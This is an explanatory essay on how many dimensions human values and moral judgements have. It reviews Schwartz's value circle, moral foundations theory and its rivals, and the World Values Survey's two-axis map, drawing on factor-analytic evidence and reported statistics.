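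Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle often correlate differently with other variables. In the 2012 study, wanting a high income from a job correlated at 0.43 with valuing control of resources, but at only 0.13 with valuing dominance over people. The importance of religion correlated at 0.59 with tradition and at 0.24 with societal security, its neighbour on the circle. Schwartz and colleagues compared every pair of neighbours on 22 outside variables, including age, attitudes and how often people pray. Each value differed significantly from its neighbours on at least two of them.

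Combining values can also hide relationships that differ in strength or direction. In an earlier Italian sample, older people scored slightly higher on universalism as a whole, with a correlation of 0.09. In a comparable sample that answered the new questionnaire, age correlated at 0.26 with protecting nature and at 0.17 with concern for equality and justice, but at −0.13 with tolerance. In research in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security were more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, but personal security did not predict this view.

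Dividing the broad values more finely, however, only modestly improves the prediction of a single attitude. In an analysis by Schwartz and colleagues, the relevant broad values explained 14.3% of the variance in agreement that it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money, and their narrower parts explained 16.5%. For agreement that homosexual couples should have the same rights as married couples, the figures were 13.0% and 15.3%. In both cases, the broad values explained about 85% as much variance as the narrower ones. The researchers expected the finer division to help with these two attitudes, so the usual gain may be smaller.

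There is less evidence about behaviour. Hanel and colleagues gave several value questionnaires to 271 psychology students in Cardiff. The 19-value questionnaire predicted prosocial behaviour, mental health and environmental behaviour better than the two other questionnaires that were reliable enough to include. But those two also differed from it in content and format, not only in the number of values, so the result doesn't show that narrow values predict better than broad ones. A fair test would score the same answers both ways, as Schwartz and colleagues did for attitudes.

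These results support treating at least some of the 19 values as separate priorities. They also make it hard to name one correct number of values, because two axes may be enough to roughly describe someone's politics, but predicting their view of immigration requires splitting security into two values.

### Tests around the world

In the largest test so far, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) gave a revised version of the 57-item questionnaire to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. They first measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to the items for one value correlate strongly. For the four broad groups of values, alpha was above 0.70 in every cultural group. For 15 of the 19 narrow values, it was above 0.60 in at least 41 cultural groups. Alpha for humility was above 0.60 in only four, the fewest for any value, and alpha for personal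 security in 16. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that no set of similar items can capture humility, because it can express either concern for others or submission to what others expect.

The researchers then made a map for each group and compared it with a pooled map of all the groups. On the pooled map, all 19 values appeared in the order that the theory by then predicted. They measured similarity with a congruence coefficient, where 1 means identical and anything above 0.90 counts as a match. All 49 groups matched the pooled map on the first dimension, and 40 matched it on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85 on the second dimension, which counts as a clear mismatch.

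To check that people distinguish the narrow values, Schwartz and Cieciuch fitted a separate model for each of the four broad groups of values. Three of these models fitted well in most of the 49 groups of respondents. The self-enhancement model, which has to separate achievement, dominance and control of resources, met the RMSEA standard in only 22. It met the standard in all 49 once a few extra links between particular items were allowed, and these links were often needed because of the items' wording. In 13 groups, for example, the items about having ambitions and being successful were more closely related than either was to the third achievement item, about having one's achievements recognised.

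Testing the four groups separately also meant that no model tested whether people distinguish humility from not upsetting others. Humility was in the self-transcendence model and not upsetting others was in the conservation model, although the two values had shared a region on the 2012 map.

The study also tested measurement invariance. Apart from some problems with self-enhancement, the items had similar loadings everywhere, so researchers can compare what each value correlates with in different places. None of the four models met the strictest condition, which is needed to compare country averages. But in a 2014 study of eight countries, Cieciuch and colleagues found that 10 of the 19 values met this condition exactly, and all 19 met it approximately under a method that tolerates small differences.

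In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60, many of them at secondary school. The values broadly formed the expected circle, though some were out of place, and reliability ranged from 0.47 for humility to 0.81 for protecting nature. In earlier Chinese research, five of six small samples fitted the theory poorly, but a later study of 10,652 students supported it.

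In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) used a Dutch national panel in which 6,768 people had rated Rokeach's values from 1 to 7. They recovered eight of Schwartz's ten values, all except power and tradition. But they had first removed items that did not suit the theory, including "the family", "happiness" and "salvation", the last because they regard religion and spirituality as a separate dimension. They also gave the software Schwartz's circle as its starting arrangement. Their result shows that most of Rokeach's list can be fitted onto the circle, but gives little evidence that someone who didn't already know the circle would find it there.

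### Objections to the circle

Critics say that centring creates the circle's oppositions because it forces some correlations to be negative. With 19 values, it forces the average correlation to only about −0.06, but it also removes people's general tendency to rate all values high or low, which would otherwise raise every correlation. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) accept that a person's average rating is meaningful in itself. They centre anyway because, like Schwartz, they want to study trade-offs.

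The arrangement does not depend on centring. Schwartz and colleagues used uncentred answers for their 2012 map and still found the values in roughly the expected order. But without centring, opposite values may not conflict at all. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) estimated correlations between −0.20 and 0.04 for values on opposite sides of the circle, in the three sets of samples that best matched the theory. People in those samples who cared more about power, for example, cared hardly any less about universalism. They gave it a lower *priority*, which is all that Schwartz's trade-offs require. But people can value both, and that matters to anyone who wants to know what people would mind losing.

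The circle also depends on the method of analysis. In *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)*, Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005) analysed answers from a representative sample of 1,896 Germans using multidimensional scaling, factor analysis of raw scores and factor analysis of centred scores. Each method could place the ten values in two dimensions, but the arrangements differed, and none produced the circle that Schwartz predicted. Steinmetz and colleagues add that multidimensional scaling is known to favour circular results.

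They therefore used a stricter test. They collected 318 correlation tables from 65 countries, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar correlations. For each cluster they fitted a model in which the correlation between two values depends on the angle between them. The model fitted three clusters well, with the values close to the predicted order. It clearly failed in two others, where the values formed two groups, one combining openness with self-enhancement and the other combining conservation with self-transcendence. One of these clusters consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. In another cluster, where many samples had used Schwartz's original questionnaire, all ten values fell in one half of the circle because they all correlated positively.

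Culture alone does not explain the failures, since other Eastern European samples belonged to a cluster that came closer to the circle. Poor measurement may partly explain them. The average reliability of the ten values is 0.57 in the European Social Survey and 0.76 in the new 57-item questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch found the circle much more consistently with the better questionnaire, but they used multidimensional scaling, which Steinmetz and colleagues consider biased. Running the stricter test on the 49 newer samples would help settle whether poor measurement contributed to the failures.

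The theory also works less well in poorer societies, at least for self-enhancement. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the CFI of the self-enhancement model correlated at 0.55 with a country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. They suggest that where resources are scarce and life is less secure, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest, because getting rich, gaining authority and succeeding may all serve the same need. Alternatively, people with less schooling may find the questions harder, or the translations may be worse. Only the first explanation would mean that the number of values people distinguish differs between societies, since the other two are problems of measurement.

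### The circle within one person

All of these results compare people with each other, but Schwartz explained the circle with a claim about individuals, that one action can seldom serve opposite values. If the circle also describes individuals, someone who ranks stimulation first, for example, should rank its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, next, and security, tradition and conformity last.

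Witte and colleagues used this prediction to classify respondents. They wrote out ten ideal rankings, one for each value a person might put first, and correlated each respondent's scores with all ten. They assigned each respondent to the ranking with the highest correlation, provided it was at least 0.50, and left the rest unclassified.

Roughly a third of people who ranked the values at random would also meet that threshold, because each person has ten chances to do so. A high proportion of classified respondents is therefore evidence for the circle only to the extent that it exceeds a third. Even a perfect match would show only how someone's priorities are arranged at one moment. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to find out whether priorities also change together, for example whether a person who comes to care more about excitement also comes to care more about pleasure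 and less about security.

### How much of the circle is in the words

People might answer two questions alike because the questions mean similar things. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the circle can be found in the wording alone, without any answers from respondents. The study used language models to convert each of the 57 items into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

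At first, the embeddings of almost all the items were similar because the items share so much phrasing ("It is important to him to…"). Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each one. They then combined the three items for each value and computed the correlations between the 19 values. Across the 171 pairs of values, these results had a correlation of 0.74 with those from the 49 cultural groups, so the text alone accounted for 55% of the variance in how similar the values are.

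Pellert and colleagues suggest treating each number in the embedding as a respondent. The subtraction then removes each respondent's average rating, which is a form of centring. Centring makes some negative correlations inevitable, but it cannot explain why they appeared between the same pairs of values as in human answers.

The embeddings also produced a roughly circular map. After rotation, its congruence with the human map was 0.88 on the first dimension and 0.82 on the second. This is a fair resemblance, but the second dimension would count as a mismatch by the standard that Schwartz and Cieciuch applied to their 49 groups. The figures come from the best of five language models. The questionnaire and papers about it are on the internet, so they may have been in the model's training data. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they never told the model what they were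 looking for.

One interpretation of this result is that the circle largely reflects language. Anyone who understands the words would give similar answers about being wealthy and having the power that money can bring, so much of the structure would come from the researchers' choice of wording. The similarity judgments that Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues collected from students support this interpretation.

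On the other reading, the embedding faintly reflects human priorities. People who want wealth often also want power, so the two subjects appear together in the text that language models learn from. Schwartz's theory would then predict the embedding's agreement with the questionnaire. The study cannot separate these readings, because an embedding mixes what words mean with what people tend to say about them.

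Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because it leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, though some of that is probably noise in people's answers. People across Europe answer the same 21 questions, in translation, in the European Social Survey. In the meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues, the values formed something close to Schwartz's circle in most of the survey's German-speaking and Nordic samples, but two groups in most of its Eastern European samples. Unless the translations caused this difference, it must come from the people who answered.

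## Moral foundations theory and the dispute over its factors

Moral foundations theory is about what people judge to be right or wrong, whereas Schwartz's questionnaires measure what matters to them in life. The theory began with a list rather than a factor analysis. In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed research in anthropology and evolutionary psychology to find kinds of moral concern that appear in many cultures. They proposed that people are born ready to have a few kinds of moral intuition, meaning quick emotional reactions to what others do, and that each culture builds its own rules on these "foundations". Brahmins in India, for instance, consider it a serious wrong for a son to eat meat within ten days of his father's death. The theory treats this as a local rule built on a widespread concern with purity.

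*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) lists the criteria for a foundation. The concern must come up when people judge third parties, trigger automatic emotional reactions, be culturally widespread, show signs of being innate, and have an evolutionary explanation. None of these criteria concerns correlations between people's answers. The founders also did not insist on a fixed number of foundations. The list began with four, added loyalty in 2007, and added liberty as a possible sixth in 2012, according to *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021).

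Most research uses five foundations. The standard questionnaire measures each with six items, three on relevance and three on judgement. For relevance items, respondents rate how much a consideration matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong. For judgement items, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement. Both use six-point scales, and two extra questions check whether respondents are paying attention.

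| Foundation | A relevance item | A judgement item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Whether someone suffered emotionally | Compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue |
| Fairness | Whether someone acted unfairly | Justice is a society's most important requirement |
| Loyalty | Whether someone showed a lack of loyalty | I am proud of my country's history |
| Authority | Whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority | All children need to learn respect for authority |
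| Purity | Whether someone did something disgusting | Chastity is an important virtue |

### Five foundations in two groups

Jesse Graham, Haidt and their colleagues published the main factor analysis of this questionnaire in 2011. They had answers from 34,476 people, mostly in Western countries, who had come to a research website to learn about their own morals. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that Graham's team compared models with one to six factors and that five correlated factors fitted best. On the measures of fit that Schwartz's team used, the five-factor model had a good RMSEA of 0.046 but a CFI of only 0.824, below the 0.90 that Schwartz's team required and the 0.95 that Zakharin and Bates want.

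The two measures can disagree when items correlate weakly, as many of these do. The CFI compares a model with a baseline that assumes no correlations. When correlations are weak, that baseline already fits fairly well, so even a decent model improves on it less. Van der Eijk and Rose's simulations also showed that such tests often reject a correct model of rating-scale answers. A low CFI therefore does not refute the five foundations, but it does mean that something else, perhaps something trivial, also makes people answer certain items alike.

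Graham's team also tested a model in which the five foundations form two broader groups. The "individualising" foundations, care and fairness, protect individuals. The "binding" foundations, loyalty, authority and purity, hold groups together. The grouping is easy to see in the correlations that Harper and Rhodes found among 322 British adults:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
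|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | 1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| **Fairness** | 0.59 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| **Loyalty** | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| **Authority** | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.68 |
| **Purity** | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1 |

The participation ratio of this table, its effective number of dimensions, is 2.8. A rough correction for random error, based on the reliabilities of the five scores (0.61 to 0.79), raises the correlation between care and fairness to 0.93 and the correlation between loyalty and authority to 0.95. It also lowers the participation ratio to 2.0, so people in this sample differ along about two dimensions in their five foundation scores.

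The two groups of foundations are best known for their link to politics. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the other three. Part of this link depends on the examples used in the questionnaire. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment by Jan Voelkel and Mark Brandt, who replaced loyalty to one's country with loyalty to one's labour union and found that liberals endorsed loyalty strongly. Loyalty may group with authority and purity partly because the questionnaire uses objects of loyalty that conservatives favour.

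### How the same questionnaire gives other counts

Harper and Rhodes arrived at three factors. They gave 428 British adults the 30 standard items together with nine items about liberty, such as whether the government interferes too much in people's lives. Parallel analysis indicated five factors, but when they extracted five, the fourth had only two items, both of which also belonged to the first, and the fifth had only three. They kept the other three factors and named them traditionalism, compassion and liberty. They acknowledged that they had departed from the parallel analysis to get a simpler and more coherent measure.

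Traditionalism consists largely of binding items and compassion consists largely of individualising items, so these two factors are close to the familiar two groups. The third factor, liberty, came entirely from the nine added items, much as the reworded questions about recycling produced their own factor.

The three factors did not fit well in the second British sample either, with a CFI of 0.77. Dropping several items raised the CFI to 0.87. The five-factor model of the standard questionnaire had a CFI of 0.73, but Harper and Rhodes had not dropped items from it in the same way, so the comparison favours their own model.

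In *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023) found a different pair of factors among 370 people aged 18 to 26 who had lived all their lives in Punjab, Pakistan. One factor consisted only of relevance items and the other only of judgement items, and each covered all five foundations. People who rated cruelty as highly relevant tended to rate disloyalty and disgusting behaviour as highly relevant too, but scores on the relevance items correlated at only 0.29 with scores on the judgement items, which measure agreement with moral statements.

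Akhtar and colleagues suggest that agreeing with moral statements involves presenting oneself as a good person, which religious norms encourage. As evidence, they found that people's felt closeness to their religion correlated at 0.23 with their judgement scores and at 0.03 with their relevance scores. Alternatively, people may settle into a habit, such as ticking high numbers, and keep to it through a block of similar questions. On either explanation, the two factors reflect how people respond to a question format rather than two kinds of moral concern.

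Question format also matters outside Pakistan. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people. It used a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on two factors, the item's foundation and its format. This model fitted much better than the usual one, and it changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes and moral decisions. Format had therefore been distorting researchers' scores as well as the factor count.

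### Seven foundations, or thirteen factors

Zakharin and Bates looked for a model that fits by current standards. They recruited 2,271 people in Britain, excluded those who failed attention checks, and randomly split the remaining 2,039 into two halves. They developed their model on one half and tested it on the other. Then they tested it on four existing data sets with 9,225 people, including samples from the United States, Australia and China, and it fitted well in all of them.

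Their model has seven foundations. It splits loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community. It splits purity into a concern with disgusting or unnatural acts and a concern with sanctity, which covers God's approval, chastity and the different roles of men and women. Care and fairness are unchanged.

The table shows how much each addition helped in the largest of the four data sets, which had 7,130 people. From the third row on, each row includes everything in the rows above it except the two-factor model.

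| Model | CFI |
|---|---|
| Two factors, individualising and binding | 0.750 |
| Five foundations | 0.813 |
| Adding a factor for each question format | 0.877 |
| Adding individualising and binding factors | 0.913 |
| Dividing loyalty and purity, to make seven foundations | 0.931 |
| Adding a left–right political "tilt" | 0.955 |
| Adding a tendency to rate everything high | 0.971 |

The extra foundations account for 0.018 of the total improvement in fit of 0.158 over the five-foundation model. Their share might have been larger if Zakharin and Bates had added them earlier, but most of the misfit seems to have had other causes. The two format factors alone account for 0.064 of the improvement.

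The tilt factor spans the foundations. In the British sample, people who scored high on it were more likely to object to rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing, and less likely to think that all children need to learn respect for authority. Zakharin and Bates interpreted it as a scale from egalitarian to conservative, but they could not rule out that it partly reflects a wish to give socially desirable answers.

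The final model has 13 factors in total for 30 items. It has 232 parameters to estimate from the data, compared with 100 for the five-factor model, and a more flexible model will nearly always fit better. Its success in new samples shows that the extra factors are not just noise. But Zakharin and Bates chose which seven factors to call foundations. Using the same model, someone else could count eight by treating political tilt as a moral outlook, or six by treating loyalty to country as one form of loyalty.

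### Does the five-factor model travel?

The largest disagreement is over whether the five-factor model holds across cultures. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) examined 30 societies and supported at least five kinds of moral concern, although the items' loadings differed between Western and non-Western societies. In a test in 27 countries, however, the five-factor model failed.

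That test used a 20-item short form and had 8,055 respondents, most of them students. In each of the first nine countries, the model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, the same sign of too many factors as in the European Social Survey. The researchers then used the pooled answers to revise the five factors, and only ten of the 20 items belonged mainly to the foundation they were meant to measure. The revised model could be estimated without such problems in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine.

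The favourable test was easier for the model to pass. According to Zakharin and Bates, it used only the 15 relevance items, which would prevent the two formats from interfering with each other. (Atari and colleagues describe it as a test of the 20-item form.) It also pooled the 30 societies into two groups, Western and non-Western, and the CFI was 0.94 in both. A five-factor model can fit a pooled group well but still fit poorly in some of the countries within it.

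The less favourable test mixed both formats, but its short questionnaire had only two items per foundation in each format, too few to estimate separate format factors. It also kept the items in a fixed order, which can make answers to adjacent questions more alike. Its respondents also differed from Graham's volunteers, who had sought out a website about morality and answered in English. People with a strong interest in morality may distinguish fairness from care, or loyalty from authority, where others give much the same answer to both. If so, differences in both respondents and method contribute to the disagreement, and these studies are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

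### Dividing fairness

Atari and colleagues, who include some of the theory's founders, wrote a new questionnaire to address these problems. They dropped the relevance format, so respondents now say how well each of 36 statements describes them. They also replaced fairness with two foundations. *Equality* is the intuition that people should receive equal treatment and equal outcomes, and *proportionality* is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution.

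The case for this division is strong. Among 3,902 people in 19 countries, the average correlation between equality and proportionality was only 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. People who favour equality therefore don't necessarily oppose rewarding merit. With the other foundations held constant, people who cared more about equality placed themselves further left, while those who cared more about proportionality placed themselves further right. A single fairness score would have hidden this difference, much as a single security score hid the difference between personal and societal security in Schwartz's work.

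The evidence that there are six foundations in total is harder to interpret. An exploratory model with six factors fitted the 19 countries very well, with a CFI of 0.979. A stricter confirmatory model, in which each item belongs to only one foundation, fitted less well, with a CFI of 0.896. But Atari and colleagues aimed for six from the beginning, writing 116 items on six topics. They discarded 80 of these in stages, often because an item did not group with the others on its topic or grouped with items on another. Partway through, parallel analyses of 73 of the items suggested five to seven factors, depending on the settings, and the researchers specified six. The good fit shows that researchers can write six coherent sets of moral questions, but it does not rule out a seventh.

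The items for some foundations are also narrower than their names. The three that load most strongly on equality all concern people having the same income or the same amount of money, so this factor may be strong partly because its items repeat each other. The purity items fit their factor less well. One that compares the human body to a temple loaded 0.37 on authority and only 0.21 on purity. The purity items also failed the test of measurement invariance that the other five foundations passed, so average purity scores are hard to compare between countries.

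Atari and colleagues also looked for the two broader groups. They treated the six foundations as a network, linked each pair by the strength of its correlation with the other four held constant, and searched for clusters. In 16 of the 19 countries they found a single cluster. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality separated from the rest, roughly as the theory had predicted. In Peru, equality formed a pair with purity. The division into individualising and binding foundations may be typical of only a few societies, most of them WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

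Later tests gave similar results. In Türkiye, the six factors fitted the answers of 1,099 people very well (CFI 0.990). But the estimated correlation between the two broader factors, individualising and binding, ranged from 0.87 to 1.30 depending on where the researchers put proportionality, so they settled on one overall moral factor above the six. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. Six factors fitted well (CFI 0.980), and the two broader factors correlated at 0.97. The purity score had a reliability of only 0.58, and equality was only loosely related to the broader factor meant to explain it.

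The overall factor could arise because some Ghanaian or Turkish respondents rate every moral statement higher than others do, even if they don't see morality as a single thing. All these analyses used uncentred ratings, which keep such differences. Centring each respondent's answers might have revealed oppositions, for instance between equality and authority.

### One template of harm

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and their colleagues reject the list of foundations altogether and argue that all moral judgement rests on perceived harm. In their view, people compare an act with a single mental template, in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and the closer the match, the worse the act seems. They call this theory *dyadic morality* because the template has two parties.

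Concerns about purity and loyalty seem to contradict this. On one judgement item, 55% of Akhtar's respondents in Punjab moderately or strongly agreed that people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed". Gray and Schein reply that what counts as harm depends on the observer. Someone who condemns a private act as disgusting may believe that it damages the person's soul, sets a bad example to children or weakens the community. Respondents may not believe the statement that no one is harmed, so researchers would have to ask them separately whether they still see a victim.

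This reply makes the theory hard to test if any moral objection can count as perceiving some harm. The theory makes a real prediction only if researchers can measure perceived harm independently and then show that it accounts for people's judgements better than their feelings about purity or loyalty do.

Counting factors cannot show which of the two theories is right. In a population where everyone condemns only harm, people could still disagree about whether a nation or a soul can be harmed. Those who believe nations can be harmed would condemn flag-burning and desertion, and those who believe souls can be harmed would condemn blasphemy and promiscuity. Researchers surveying this population would find a loyalty factor and a purity factor, even though everyone judges by harm alone. Conversely, five separate moral instincts could produce a single factor if a strict upbringing strengthened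 all of them.

Even if all moral judgements followed a single template, predicting them would still require knowing whom a person regards as capable of suffering, what they count as damage, and how they judge intentions. Two people who share the template can therefore disagree about abortion, eating meat and insults to the dead.

### Seven elements and their combinations

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of *morality as cooperation* starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Curry argues that moral rules solve the distinct problems that cooperation raises. He identifies seven such rules: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. His team has looked for all seven in ethnographic records from 60 societies and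 in questionnaire answers.

Curry and colleagues, as summarised by Zakharin and Bates, object that moral foundations theory includes concerns that are not distinctively moral, such as purity. They also think it merges kinds of cooperation that should be separate and leaves out others, such as heroism. The theory's defenders could answer that many people treat purity as a moral matter, whether or not it helps anyone cooperate. Part of the disagreement is about what the word "moral" should cover, which factor analysis cannot settle.

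Respondents in the Turkish study answered both questionnaires. A six-factor model fitted the moral foundations items (CFI = 0.990), and a seven-factor model fitted the cooperation items (CFI = 0.997). The number of moral factors found in the same people therefore depended on the questionnaire.

The researchers also compared how well the questionnaires predicted other things. The moral foundations items explained on average 12% of the differences in measures such as religiosity and political views, compared with 5% for the cooperation items. In a game where players could keep money or put it into a pool that was doubled and shared equally, total scores on the cooperation questionnaire correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the pool, compared with 0.06 for the moral foundations questionnaire. Both correlations are low, so neither questionnaire is a good predictor of how people will act when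 money is at stake.

Curry and colleagues have also proposed that the seven kinds of cooperation combine, as chemical elements combine into molecules, and they suggested an example for each of the 21 possible pairs. Family and deference give filial piety, the duty to respect one's parents; group loyalty and bravery give patriotism; and fairness and property give the rule of waiting in a queue.

Seven elements have 35 combinations of three, and 127 combinations of any size from one to seven. If an act can uphold an element, violate it or leave it untouched, there are 3<sup>7</sup> − 1, or 2,186, patterns involving at least one element. A short list of elements is therefore compatible with many distinct moral situations.

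How much an observer must learn about a person's judgements depends on how the elements combine. In the simplest case their effects add up, so an observer who knows how much weight the person gives each of the seven could predict the verdict on any of the 2,186 patterns. But suppose a mayor gives a public contract to an unqualified sister. Helping family is normally good, so adding up the elements would make this better than giving the contract to an equally unqualified stranger. Most people would presumably think it worse, because the unfairness makes helping family count against the mayor.

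A model that includes such effects between pairs of elements has 28 weights instead of seven. If every combination can have its own effect, it has 127, even when each element is only present or absent. Most items in the moral questionnaires mention one concern at a time, so they provide little information about these effects. A few items set concerns against each other, such as the one on whether people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong, but the standard scoring counts agreement with it only as loyalty.

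## National averages and the two axes of the World Values Survey

Schwartz and the moral psychologists compared individuals, but the best-known map of the world's values compares countries by their average answers. Its data come from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative national samples since 1981. By 2001, it and a related European survey had covered 81 societies with more than 85% of the world's population. The questionnaire has hundreds of questions on topics including religion, work and politics.

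The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarise the differences between countries with two axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims more broadly that people's belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. The usual evidence is that the two axes explain more than 70% of the variance.

### Building the map

Inglehart's first version of the analysis, from 1997, used 22 variables from surveys in 43 societies. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe how they reduced these to ten to include more countries, since a country drops out of the analysis if its survey left out any of the questions. They kept items that represented the two axes in the earlier analysis and had appeared in the same format in all four rounds of the survey. They averaged the answers to each item within each national survey,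 then ran a factor analysis of the averages, extracting two factors.

The table gives the ten items and their loadings. The last column comes from Inglehart and Wayne Baker's analysis of individual answers, first published in 2000.

| Item | Loading, national averages | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional (opposite: secular-rational)** | | |
| God is very important in my life | 0.91 | 0.70 |
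| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Strong national pride | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority would be good | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| **Survival (opposite: self-expression)** | | |
| Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Not very happy | 0.81 | 0.59 |
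| Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Has not signed a petition and would not | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| One must be very careful about trusting people | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The first axis mainly separates religious societies from secular ones. In societies where people consider God important, they also tend to reject divorce and euthanasia, and to say that making their parents proud is a main goal in life. The second axis separates societies where people put security first from those where they put more weight on choosing how to live. At the survival end, people are more likely to think that men make better political leaders, and less likely to accept foreigners or gay people as neighbours.

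Inglehart and Welzel expected two axes because they believe economic development has two stages. Industrialisation makes societies more secular, and the later move to a service and knowledge economy makes people care more about self-expression. On their map of 80 societies, all the high-income countries lie towards the secular, self-expressive corner and all the low-income countries towards the opposite corner. People in the United States are much more traditional than people in other rich countries.

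Three of the five items on the second axis are not values in the usual sense. Happiness is a state, signing a petition is an action, and distrust is a belief about other people. These items help show how life differs between Sweden and Moldova, but a person can be unhappy and distrustful while valuing self-expression highly. The axis therefore partly measures people's circumstances.

### What the 71% covers

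The two factors explain 46% and 25% of the variance in national averages on ten items, or 71% together. The researchers chose these items partly because they fitted the two axes.

Selecting a shorter list of variables raised the share of variance explained, but it did not create the axes. With the longer list, two dimensions accounted for "over half" of the variance between countries, according to *Exploring the Unknown*. Countries' positions are nearly the same on either list, since each five-item axis correlates at 0.95 or more with its eleven-item version. Inglehart and Welzel say they could have raised the share further by choosing five questions about religion, but they wanted to cover a range of topics.

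The axes also predict answers to questions outside the ten. Inglehart and Welzel list 24 other variables that are closely related to the first axis, with a median correlation of 0.61. The axis therefore explains about 37% of the variation between countries on a typical variable on the list. This is impressive for a single number, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, even though these variables were chosen for their close relationship to the axis.

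The two factors explain much less of the variance among individuals. Across 165,594 people in 65 societies, they explained 26% and 13% of the variance in the same ten items, or 39% together. If the ten items were completely unrelated, two components would explain 20%. If each published percentage is an eigenvalue's share of the total variance, the participation ratio is between 3.0 and 3.5 for the national averages and between 6.2 and 7.6 for individuals, depending on how the remaining variance is distributed. Individuals therefore differ along about twice as many effective dimensions as countries do, even though the items were chosen to represent two dimensions.

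### How averaging raises correlations

An invented example shows why the two levels can differ so much. Four people in each of three countries rate the importance of God and their opposition to abortion from 1 to 10. Each pair of numbers lists the rating for God first.

| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 6 | 6, 2 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
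| B | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| C | 4, 4 | 4, 8 | 8, 4 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |

Within each country, the two ratings are unrelated. Among all 12 people, they correlate at only 0.14. But the three national averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. One dimension explains 57% of the variance among the people and 100% of the variance among the averages.

Inglehart and Welzel attribute the lower individual loadings to random measurement error, much of which cancels out when researchers average many answers. Such error is surely part of the explanation, but the invented example contains none. There, averaging cancels out real disagreement between people in the same country, such as devout people who accept abortion and atheists who oppose it.

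The published loadings also suggest that error is not the whole explanation. If it were, error would have to account for roughly 54% of the variance in the security item, whose loading falls from 0.87 to 0.59, but only about 9% in the trust item, whose loading hardly changes. But the security item should be the more reliable of the two, because it is an index built from four priorities and the trust item is a single question.

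How much we can learn about people from the national map also depends on how much of the variation in values lies between countries. Using several international data sets, including the World Values Survey, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found in 2011 that there was more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and that most of the differences in values were between people within the same country. If 14% of the variance lay between countries, as in the invented example, and two axes captured 71% of that, a country's position on the map would account for only about 10% of the differences between people.

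### Nine factors, or the same two axes turned

Other researchers have found more factors in the same survey. *Testing an EU-Candidate's Place on the Maps* (Tausch and Heshmati, 2014) analysed 30 variables for 92,289 people in 68 countries. The analysis used individual answers, allowed the factors to correlate, and used Kaiser's rule to decide how many to keep. It found nine factors that together explained 47% of the variance, with the first two explaining about 17%.

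The largest factor combined four questions about whether it is ever justifiable to cheat on taxes, dodge a fare, accept a bribe or claim benefits one is not entitled to. Inglehart's ten items could not have revealed this factor. Bangladesh and Turkey were among the countries where people objected most to such conduct. The second factor, traditional religion, resembles Inglehart's first axis, and another, which combined tolerance with respect for others, resembles his second. The rest included hostility to immigrants and people of other races, and distrust of the army and the press.

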